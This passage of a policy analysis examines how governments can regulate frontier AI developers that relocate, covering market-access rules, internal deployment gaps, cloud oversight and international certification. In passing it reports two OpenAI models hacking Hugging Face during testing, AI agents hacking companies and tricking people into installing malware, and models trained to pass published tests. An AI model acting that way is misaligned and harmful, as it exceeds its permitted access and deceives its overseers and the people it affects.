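A government can influence a developer through its sales, its local operations, its supply of computing power, or its owners and lenders.

| What the government controls | Example | After the developer moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to its residents | EU AI Act | Survives while the developer sells there |
| Staff, offices and data centres on its territory | A limit on training runs | Lost, except over whatever stays behind |
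| Chips and cloud services | American export controls | Survives while the country's companies supply the developer |
| Ownership and finance | China's order to undo the sale of Manus | Survives while owners, founders or money remain within reach |

The United States has by far the most control over chips and finance. If Redwood Research is right that Washington could stop a developer from leaving, it could probably also regulate one that had left, as long as the developer still needed American chips or banks. Britain has much less leverage. If a developer closed its London laboratory, Britain could still set conditions on sales to British customers, but the developer would lose less by giving up those sales than by giving up the whole EU market.

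### Rules that follow the product

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, considered requiring developers to get a licence before deploying a frontier model, and perhaps before developing one. A developer could avoid a development licence by training its models abroad, but it would still need a deployment licence wherever its customers were.

Suppose a rule costs a developer $300 million a year, training abroad would cost it an extra $100 million, and it makes $2 billion a year in profit from customers in the country. If the rule applies only to training inside the country, the developer saves $200 million by leaving. If the rule applies to every model sold in the country, the developer can escape it only by giving up the $2 billion, so it complies. A market-access rule can therefore be much stricter than a location rule before it drives a company away.

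The EU AI Act mainly regulates access to the EU market. Article 2 covers companies that place a general-purpose model on that market, wherever they are based. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling there.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), selling through another company doesn't in itself remove a developer's duties. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells it in the EU. The developer remains responsible for the model unless it has clearly ruled out the model's use in the EU, in which case the Singapore company takes over the duties.

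Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with no staff or property in Europe might ignore a request or a fine, but the Commission could then restrict its sales there. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mostly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. Discussions may work less well with a company that has little to lose in Europe.

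New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, according to Pozza, Scott and White. A developer that moved from Manhattan to New Jersey would still have to comply for any model it offered to New Yorkers. California's SB 53 has no such territorial limit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's limit could help its law survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts states from interfering with interstate trade.

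### Models that never go on sale

The largest gap in market-access rules concerns internal deployment, in which a company uses a model it developed without offering it to anyone else. Such use can be riskier than a public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe versions of models that comply with any request, and internal systems that can change a company's code or start training runs. Two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

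Internal models also tend to be ahead of public ones. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers these models. The Act applies to a general-purpose model once a company has placed it on the market. It also applies to AI systems, which combine a model with other software and tools, once a company puts them into service, including "for own use in the Union". *Recital 97*, part of the explanatory text that introduces the Act, treats a model as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

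Kwon and Casper, like Pistillo, think this would bring most internal models used in the EU under the Act, since a model needs software and tools to do much useful work. But the recital then exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Its next sentence says that models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could cite that sentence against a frontier developer that claimed the exemption.

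The European Commission's guidelines count a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to serving customers or that affect people's rights in the EU. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 2 of the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, along with research and testing before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper argue that a company using AI to speed up the development of its next commercial model should not qualify for the scientific exemption.

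Relocation could put an internal model beyond even a broad reading of the Act. If a developer closed its EU offices and used a new model only in Texas, to help design the next one, that would not be its "own use in the Union". Pistillo points out that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU, which could include research results that a developer sends to its European staff. A developer with no European staff could avoid that provision too. The Commission might still make the untested argument that the model was essential to a product sold in Europe.

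The gap is narrower for a model that the developer later sells in Europe. According to the European Commission (2025), the developer's duties to assess and reduce risks begin with the main training run and last for the model's whole life. Before that run, the developer must estimate how much computing it will use. If the total will exceed the threshold for the most capable models, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission could therefore learn of a model in Texas months before its release. If the developer has signed the EU's code of practice, its report on a model it sells must also describe how it plans to use other AI models to improve that one over the next six months.

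| Law | Model used only inside the company | If all of that use takes place elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably covered if staff use it in the EU | Perhaps covered if someone in the EU uses its output |
| California's SB 53 | Covered, but the law leaves "extensive" internal use undefined | No stated territorial limit, so courts may have to decide |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Covered, but with the same undefined term | Not covered if the developer also trained the model outside New York |

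California's and New York's laws both require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. As written, California's requirement would still apply to a developer that moved to Texas. New York's law is very similar, but a difference in one clause means that its requirement would not apply to a model that the developer trained and used only in Texas, even if it sold its other models in New York.

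A government could close much of this legal gap by requiring any company that sells one frontier model in its market to disclose, as a condition of selling there, the risks of all the others it uses, including those customers never see. Checking these disclosures would be harder. Kwon and Casper point out that the state laws require only summaries, not the underlying test results, and that for an internal model there are no user complaints or independent research to compare the summaries with.

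Moving abroad would make checking even harder, because a regulator usually needs the host government's permission to inspect a foreign laboratory. Employees could help by reporting risks. California protects some who do, and the AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But an employee in another country may doubt that California or the EU could protect them from retaliation there.

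Some gaps in oversight exist whether or not developers relocate. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But its penalty for refusing, a ban on deployment, would apply only to models released outside the company. As Kwon and Casper note, a developer could therefore keep using a powerful model internally without cooperating.

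### Watching through the cloud

A government that cannot inspect a developer may be able to get information from the company that rents chips to that developer. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that the law require these companies to secure their data centres, keep records of large customers, check what those customers are doing and, in some cases, cut them off. Banks do something similar when they verify customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

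A cloud provider already has billing records and basic data on how customers use its chips. Heim and colleagues think it could use these to estimate how much computing a job has used and to tell whether the job is training a large model or running a finished one. The records could therefore reveal an undeclared training run. But the provider could not tell what data the developer used or whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, unless it could see the developer's code and data.

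These duties could still apply after some moves, because they would fall on the company that runs the data centre rather than on the building. If a developer moved its training from Virginia to Malaysia but stayed with an American cloud provider, the US government could still require the provider to report it. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the requirement could cover many foreign data centres. If the developer switched to a local provider, the US government would lose that information unless the host government had similar rules. Heim and colleagues therefore say their plan depends on many countries adopting it. A developer that owned its chips would also have to report on itself.

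The United States has not built such a system. A 2023 executive order called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Later measures, such as the AI Diffusion Rule and the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, dealt more with who could use American technology than with whether developers had tested their models.

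Governments could also make the supply of new chips depend on a developer's safety record. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only developers that accept oversight should be able to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. He points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each nuclear good controlled by an international group of suppliers has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. A developer that moved would soon need new chips, so the supplying countries would keep some influence over it. They would lose much of that influence if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips, or if the new host country could make its own.

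### How a threat can weaken a rule

A developer can weaken oversight without moving if its government believes the developer might leave. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in which a government first decides whether to adopt a rule. Companies then comply with the rule or evade it. If they evade it, the government can tolerate this or extend its reach, for example by applying the rule to foreign conduct that affects its residents. Companies can then leave the market. The possible results are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

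A government may weaken a rule in advance to keep a developer from leaving. Suppose a strict rule would prevent harm worth 50 to a country, but the country would lose 80 if the developer left. A lighter rule would prevent harm worth 35, and the developer would certainly stay. The developer would lose 30 under the strict rule, 10 under the lighter one and 60 by leaving. It would therefore stay under either rule, but it would gain 20 by persuading the government to choose the lighter one.

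If the government knew the cost of leaving, it would choose the strict rule. If it thinks there is a probability *q* that the developer would leave, the strict rule is worth 50 − 80*q* to the country, which is less than the weaker rule's 35 whenever *q* is above 18.75%. A threat to leave can therefore lead the government to weaken the rule even if it thinks the developer would probably stay. If *q* is above 62.5%, the government would prefer no rule to the strict one.

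A market-access rule makes a threat to relocate less believable, because a developer that moved would still have to pay the cost of complying. The developer would have to threaten to stop selling, as Altman did in 2023, and stopping would usually cost it more. Extending a rule to foreign developers can therefore strengthen a government's position even if no developer moves.

### Concessions on record

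Governments have softened several AI rules, but it is hard to trace any of these changes to a threat to relocate. According to MultiState, New York's final law dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and reduced the fines. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that some safety advocates thought the changes considerably weakened the law. The governor negotiated the changes while the Trump administration was threatening to challenge state AI laws in court, and that threat could explain them just as well as a fear of losing companies. The legislature may also have wanted to match California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the changes as bringing the two laws closer together.

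The EU's digital omnibus delayed some rules but added others. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, the omnibus banned AI tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent and gave the AI Office central responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI's warning that engineers would leave California may have influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but he still supported emergency shutdown powers two years later.

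In its climate policy, the EU gave industry more free carbon permits than the risk of relocation justified. Governments could make the same mistake with AI safety rules, because they know even less about what a move would cost a frontier developer.

Attracting companies can weaken oversight too. Ireland's privacy regulator leads EU cases against many American technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured the regulator, making it serve their interests, and so prevented enforcement of EU privacy law. A frontier developer cannot choose a lenient national regulator in the same way, because the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models throughout the EU.

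### Do standards fall or rise?

If governments compete for developers, each may lower its standards for fear that another will do so first. Houston and colleagues found that bank lending flowed towards countries with lighter rules, which suggests that lowering standards can attract business. Trump's January 2025 order replaced Biden-era safety policies with a lighter approach. Lancieri and colleagues thought it might encourage companies to shift operations to the United States and make it harder for other countries to maintain strict rules.

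Later events don't fit a simple race to the bottom. California, New York and Illinois adopted safety laws after that order, and the EU kept its duties for frontier models. The main constraint on the states was pressure from the federal government, not competition from a more lenient country. But no government has yet imposed a safety rule so strict that developers would gain much by moving to a rival jurisdiction, so the theory has not been seriously tested.

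Large markets can also spread strict standards, because one product for the whole world can be cheaper to make than a separate one for each country. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple adopted them globally. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the AI Act will have the same effect, since Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe.

Whether a safety rule spreads in this way probably depends on what it requires. A developer can easily add a filter for European users alone, but removing a dangerous capability during training changes the model for everyone unless the developer maintains two versions. If a developer finds a serious flaw while testing a model for the EU, it also knows about that flaw when it sells the same model in India. But companies may also have influenced the EU, since the EU's code largely matches what the biggest developers were already doing.

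Common standards can be low. New York moved closer to California partly by dropping requirements, although it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting most serious incidents, compared with California's 15 days. A developer operating in both states has to meet the shorter deadline in New York and may find it simplest to use it everywhere.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against competing through weak rules. He claims that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. He also argues that a country gains little by sacrificing safety for speed, since the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

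The research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation is mostly about the environment, and it supports a weaker claim than Abiri makes. One review found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. Small effects are a reason to doubt that companies will leave, but they do not show that regulation attracts them. If regulated countries do receive more investment, the reason may be that they are richer and have better courts. Most new AI compute has gone to the United States, which has lighter safety rules than Europe, but electricity supply and construction times may explain that.

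If rivals can match a new model within months, as he argues, a country gains little by lowering its standards to attract the company that built it. But a country that restricts its own developers also gets only a few months of protection before foreign developers have similar models, unless it can regulate them too.

### A second host country

Moving part of the industry abroad could also protect developers and their customers from a government that abuses its power. If a developer comparable to Anthropic had been based in Europe and had not relied on American chips, customers would have had an alternative during the June shutdown. A second government with its own frontier developer would have more experts who could test models and question the first government's claims about them.

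A branch of an American company, such as Anthropic's London office, does not give a second host country independence from the US government. For that, the country would need a developer that the US government could not shut down, and such a developer could also continue with a dangerous model after the US government had ordered it to stop. The effect on global safety would depend on whether the host government was itself willing and able to stop the model.

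## Can governments make rules predictable without making them weaker?

A government that wants to keep developers without lowering its standards can try to make its rules easier to predict. How much this reduces safety depends on why the rules would otherwise change. The public loses little if the government rules out changes made because a new official distrusts a particular company. But a promise to leave the rules alone could make the public much less safe if researchers later found a model to be dangerous.

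### The price of a promise

*Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) models a government that wants a firm to invest now, although the firm would rather wait for news. The project costs 6 and yields 1 in each of two periods, so the firm needs a subsidy averaging 4 to break even. The government does not yet know how easily it will be able to afford the subsidy. Each unit is equally likely to cost it 1 or 2. The firm can invest at once or wait until the second period, when everyone will know the cost of the subsidy.

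If the government could limit the subsidy to a firm that invested at once, it would promise 8 if the subsidy proved cheap and nothing if it proved costly. But governments often cannot tie a policy to the date of each firm's investment. Without that condition, the firm would respond to the same promise by waiting. It would give up the first period's income and invest only if the subsidy turned out to be 8. It would gain 3 half the time, an average of 1.5, whereas investing at once would gain it nothing on average. To stop the firm from waiting, the government has to promise 5 if the subsidy is cheap and 3 if it is costly.

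| Subsidy if cheap | Subsidy if costly | Average subsidy | Expected cost to the state | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4, if the firm had to invest at once | Waits |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | Invests at once |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Invests at once |

The average stays at 4, but the state pays 1.5 more because it can no longer save its money for times when subsidies are cheap. The firm only breaks even, so it gains nothing from the extra spending. A completely fixed subsidy would cost the state even more without making the firm invest any sooner. The firm doesn't wait because it will get 3 in the bad case, which fits Bernanke's argument that only possible bad news is a reason to wait. The government therefore needs to guarantee a minimum and can leave the rest of the policy open.

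In a longer version of the model, bad news can arrive at any of several dates. The government should be most generous when it arrives soon after the firm invests, because the firm could have learned of it before investing by waiting only a short time, but would have had to wait years to learn of later news.

### From subsidies to safety rules

The model covers subsidies and government purchases, so it needs several changes to describe a safety rule. First, a safety rule costs the developer money. Suppose a project costs 6 and will bring in 8, plus 1 in each of the next two years. Without a rule, the developer would gain 4 by building now and 3 by waiting a year. During that year, researchers will find out whether a new kind of AI model is safe or dangerous, with equal odds. The government would like to impose a burden of 8 if it is dangerous and none if it is safe.

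The developer would wait, for the same reason as the firm in the subsidy model. It would build now only if the government promised that the burden would never exceed 5. That promise would force the government to accept a weaker rule exactly when the models were dangerous. Providing certainty could therefore leave the public less protected, whereas in the subsidy model it costs the state money.

A government could avoid this by keeping the full burden of 8 and paying the developer 3 in compensation. This would leave the developer in the same position, at taxpayers' expense. But a company that expects compensation has less reason to avoid building something dangerous. Compensation would do less harm if it went to data centre owners, who have little control over whether someone else's model is dangerous.

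The model also assumes that the government wants the firm to invest early. A government that doubts an AI system is safe may prefer that the developer wait for better evidence, and then it has no reason to give anything up to provide certainty. The model also leaves out rivals and a second country. A developer in a race may go ahead at once regardless of what the government promises, so a promise would probably affect the construction of data centres more than the timing of training runs. Finally, the model assumes that the government keeps its word, but Spain broke its promises on solar plants.

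In the model, the subsidy varies only with what it costs the state. Choi, Schlom and Zhu point out that a government trying only to spend less would gain nothing by adding random variation. Much of the uncertainty that American developers face looks more like random variation than a response to evidence. They cannot tell whether a state law will survive a federal challenge, or whether an official will treat them differently from a competitor. A government could remove much of this uncertainty without weakening its response to dangerous models.

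### Why flexibility is worth more in AI

AI changes so quickly that a rule can become poorly targeted within months. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which produced better answers by using more computing power on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

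The known dangers change too. In September 2026, the sponsors of three state safety laws cited reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, New York State Assembly, 2026). California's law had been in force for only eight months. If the state had promised in January to leave it unchanged for five years, it would now have to break that promise or leave the gap in its law open.

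*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and replace them with specific rules as good practice emerges. Regulators would watch developers closely in the meantime. Specific rules give companies more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues accept the added uncertainty partly because they think frontier developers, with millions of customers and valuations in the billions, can handle it.

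Wealthier companies are less likely to leave, but they still have a reason to wait before investing. The firm in the subsidy model waits even though it is indifferent to risk. Broad principles could therefore delay some investment, even by companies that could survive any rule the regulator might adopt.

A government could fix the procedure for setting requirements while letting the requirements themselves change. A law could settle who writes the requirements, what evidence they must consider, how often they may revise them and how companies can object. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) made a similar suggestion for certificates in *AI Certification*. They thought certificates should emphasise lasting criteria for how a company governs itself and update the technical criteria as AI changes. A developer would still not know what next year's requirements would cost, but it could rule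 out a sudden, unexplained requirement.

Much then depends on who runs the procedure. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies plan a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Such a body could revise its standards faster than a legislature. But FINRA answers to a government regulator, and if the new body had no similar supervision, the developers could keep its standards low.

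### Guidance, notice and thresholds

Published guidance can reduce uncertainty about what a rule requires and how officials will enforce it without lowering the standard. Stern estimates that guidelines cut approval times for heart devices by about 40%, which suggests that the benefit can be large. Guidance helps most when it specifies what is enough to comply. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a system complies if it meets certain European standards. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has an audited process for managing AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe.

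Guidance can make rules less protective because companies may do what it lists and not look for other risks. If officials publish their exact tests, a developer can also train a model to pass them. Officials could limit this by publishing the standard and the consequences of failing it while keeping the test questions secret.

A notice period settles when a requirement will begin, but not what it will contain or whether a later government will reverse it. In Chen's model of wind farms, early notice produced only 14% of the benefit of a guarantee. During the notice period, the public is protected only by the old rules, and developers may hurry to release models before the new requirement begins. Six months' notice might suit a requirement that companies rebuild their computer security, but it would be far too long for a ban on releasing models that can help someone make weapons, because developers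 could release several such models in that time.

Governments can also announce what they will require once models reach a stated level of capability. For instance, a law might require outside testing and stronger protection against theft for any model that could carry out a cyberattack unaided. Developers would no longer have to guess how politicians will react to more capable models, and the rules would not be weaker, because the requirements become stricter as the danger grows. A developer would still have to guess when its models will reach the threshold, but it knows more about that than anyone else does.

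Capability is difficult to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Training compute is easier to measure, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. States could also count compute differently, for example by including or excluding failed training runs, so one state's law could cover a model that a nearly identical law in another state would miss.

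Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend a large amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. A government would need to revise this figure less often than a compute threshold. It could also use spending to decide which companies must submit to independent tests, and use the results to decide what else they must do. A company then could not escape the law by not testing its models. A small company using a cheaper method could still build a dangerous model without reaching the spending threshold.

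### Protection for companies that obeyed the old rules

A government can promise not to punish a company for conduct that was lawful at the time. It can go further and exempt existing models or facilities from a new rule. Both measures reduce uncertainty about reversals, but the exemption weakens regulation much more.

The first promise weakens regulation very little, because the new rule still applies to everything the company does from then on. It could do some harm if it also protected companies from lawsuits, because companies may take more care without that protection, as Rogers suggests device makers do.

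An exemption for existing models could leave a dangerous one in use for as long as its developer wanted to keep selling it. An exemption for an existing data centre is safer if it covers only matters such as planning and electricity. The government could also follow the logic of the subsidy model by making the exemption strongest in the first year or two after construction and then letting it fade. That would discourage companies from delaying construction without binding the government for the 30-year life of a power connection.

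### Emergency orders, reasons and appeals

Frontier developers worry about sudden orders such as the June 2026 directive. A law could reduce this uncertainty about enforcement by stating what kind of danger justifies an order, who may issue one and how long it lasts. How much such a law would weaken safety protections depends largely on whether officials must prevail at a hearing before they act.

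Suppose a hearing takes ten days. A dangerous model would do $500 million of damage a day while it stayed online, and switching off a harmless one would cost $50 million a day. If officials are right in one case out of five, holding the hearing first costs an average of 0.2 × 10 × $500 million, or $1 billion. Letting them act first costs an average of 0.8 × 10 × $50 million, or $400 million. With these figures, holding the hearing first would cost less only if officials were wrong in more than ten cases out of eleven.

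A government could let officials stop a model immediately but make the order lapse after, say, two weeks unless a court extended it. Defining an emergency narrowly is riskier, because a law that covered only dangers already foreseen would not let officials act against new ones. An emergency power is most useful against new dangers.

Requiring officials to give reasons also makes enforcement easier to predict, because other companies can learn from each decision. The Commerce Department did not publish its June order, so other developers could not tell which jailbreaks would lead to a similar order. Giving reasons reduces safety only slightly if officials can withhold details that would help an attacker. A judge with the necessary clearance would then review the secret evidence.

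An appeal gives a company some protection against an arbitrary official, but only if the court rules quickly. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, it did not. A right to appeal would help more if the court had a deadline. But judges may know too little about AI to decide well in a few days, and a mistaken ruling could put a dangerous model back online.

### Why postponement is a poor substitute

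Governments under pressure from companies often postpone a deadline, as the EU did with its digital omnibus. Postponement temporarily lowers the cost of complying with a rule, and so makes the rule less strict during that time. It makes the rule more predictable only if companies believe the new date and legislators don't change the content. If legislators use the extra time to renegotiate the rule, companies remain uncertain for longer, and the rule doesn't protect the public in the meantime.

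Postponing a deadline also penalises companies that prepared early. Suppose a company built a compliance system in time for the original date and pays $3 million a year to run it. If the government postpones the deadline by 16 months, the company will have spent $4 million that a less diligent competitor saved.

Postponing a deadline makes the next one less believable. If preparing at the last minute would cost an extra $2 million, a company should prepare early only if it puts the chance of another postponement below one third. Each delay raises that estimate, so fewer companies prepare early, and their lack of preparation becomes an argument for another delay.

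Sometimes a government has good reason to postpone a deadline, for example if it has not finished the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. It could then set the new deadline a fixed time after it publishes the standards. It could also promise that companies that had already complied in good faith would not have to redo their work for several years, unless the standards revealed a serious flaw.

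### Certifying countries instead of companies

One government's promises cannot stop another from offering lighter rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries that had put agreed minimum standards into law and were able to enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so governments would not have to open their developers' laboratories to foreign inspectors.

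Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them. Countries might have to adopt these trade restrictions to get certified. Punishing a country that breaks an international agreement usually takes political effort, so governments often leave it to each other. Under this proposal, enforcement would happen unless governments acted to stop it.

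Similarly, in civil aviation, an international organisation sets minimum safety standards, and national authorities license aircraft and crews. China, for example, recognises a foreign licence only if the requirements for it are at least as strict as the international minimum.

Certification would remove most of the gain from moving. In the earlier example, a developer saved $200 million a year by training abroad. If the new host had to impose the same $300 million rule to keep its certificate, the developer would save nothing and still pay the extra $100 million for the foreign site. If it moved to an uncertified country, it would avoid the rule but lose its customers in every certified country. It could still gain by leaving a country whose rules were much stricter than the minimum.

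The proposal would also address models that a developer never sells. A market-access rule may not apply to a model used only inside a company in another country, but certification would depend on how that country regulated its own developers. The proposal would also make rules harder to reverse, because a government that repealed them would risk its companies' foreign sales.

The same feature could make the rules too rigid, because many governments would have to agree before the minimum could rise. A standard that lagged behind the technology would give companies certainty but little safety. Trager and colleagues suggested requiring licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's present threshold, and expected regulators to adjust the figure over time. They also acknowledged that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods, and that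 the strict version of the agreement might unravel if a country with a large market left.

### What has come of the idea

No organisation yet certifies countries for the safety of frontier AI, but governments have made more progress on testing methods. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed to work towards common practices and run joint tests, and had reached their third joint exercise by July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Shared methods could let a developer use the same test results in several countries, but they do not oblige any country to require tests.

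A less ambitious option is mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's certificates. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that this would save companies from proving the same thing repeatedly, and that existing networks of accreditation bodies could be extended to AI. Without a common minimum standard, however, companies could go to the most lenient certifier. *Position* (2026) favours shared standards but warns that they can entrench large companies and exclude those with little capacity to deal with regulation.

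Governments are pursuing competing international projects. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China supports. On September 22, leaders and ministers from 21 other governments joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). This is close to what Trager and colleagues proposed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call.

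Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the American government planned to press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027 and hopes to use the position to reach an agreement on human control, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

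Britain's plan may prolong uncertainty at home. The government intends to seek this international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A developer in London therefore has to guess how negotiations will end among governments that disagree about whether to have such an agreement.

The 21 governments could start without the largest powers. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group begin while wider talks continue, which they think could make a broad agreement easier to reach. The 21 include Germany, Canada and the Netherlands, which has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. But if the United States remained uncertified, they would have to refuse American models, on which many of their businesses depend.
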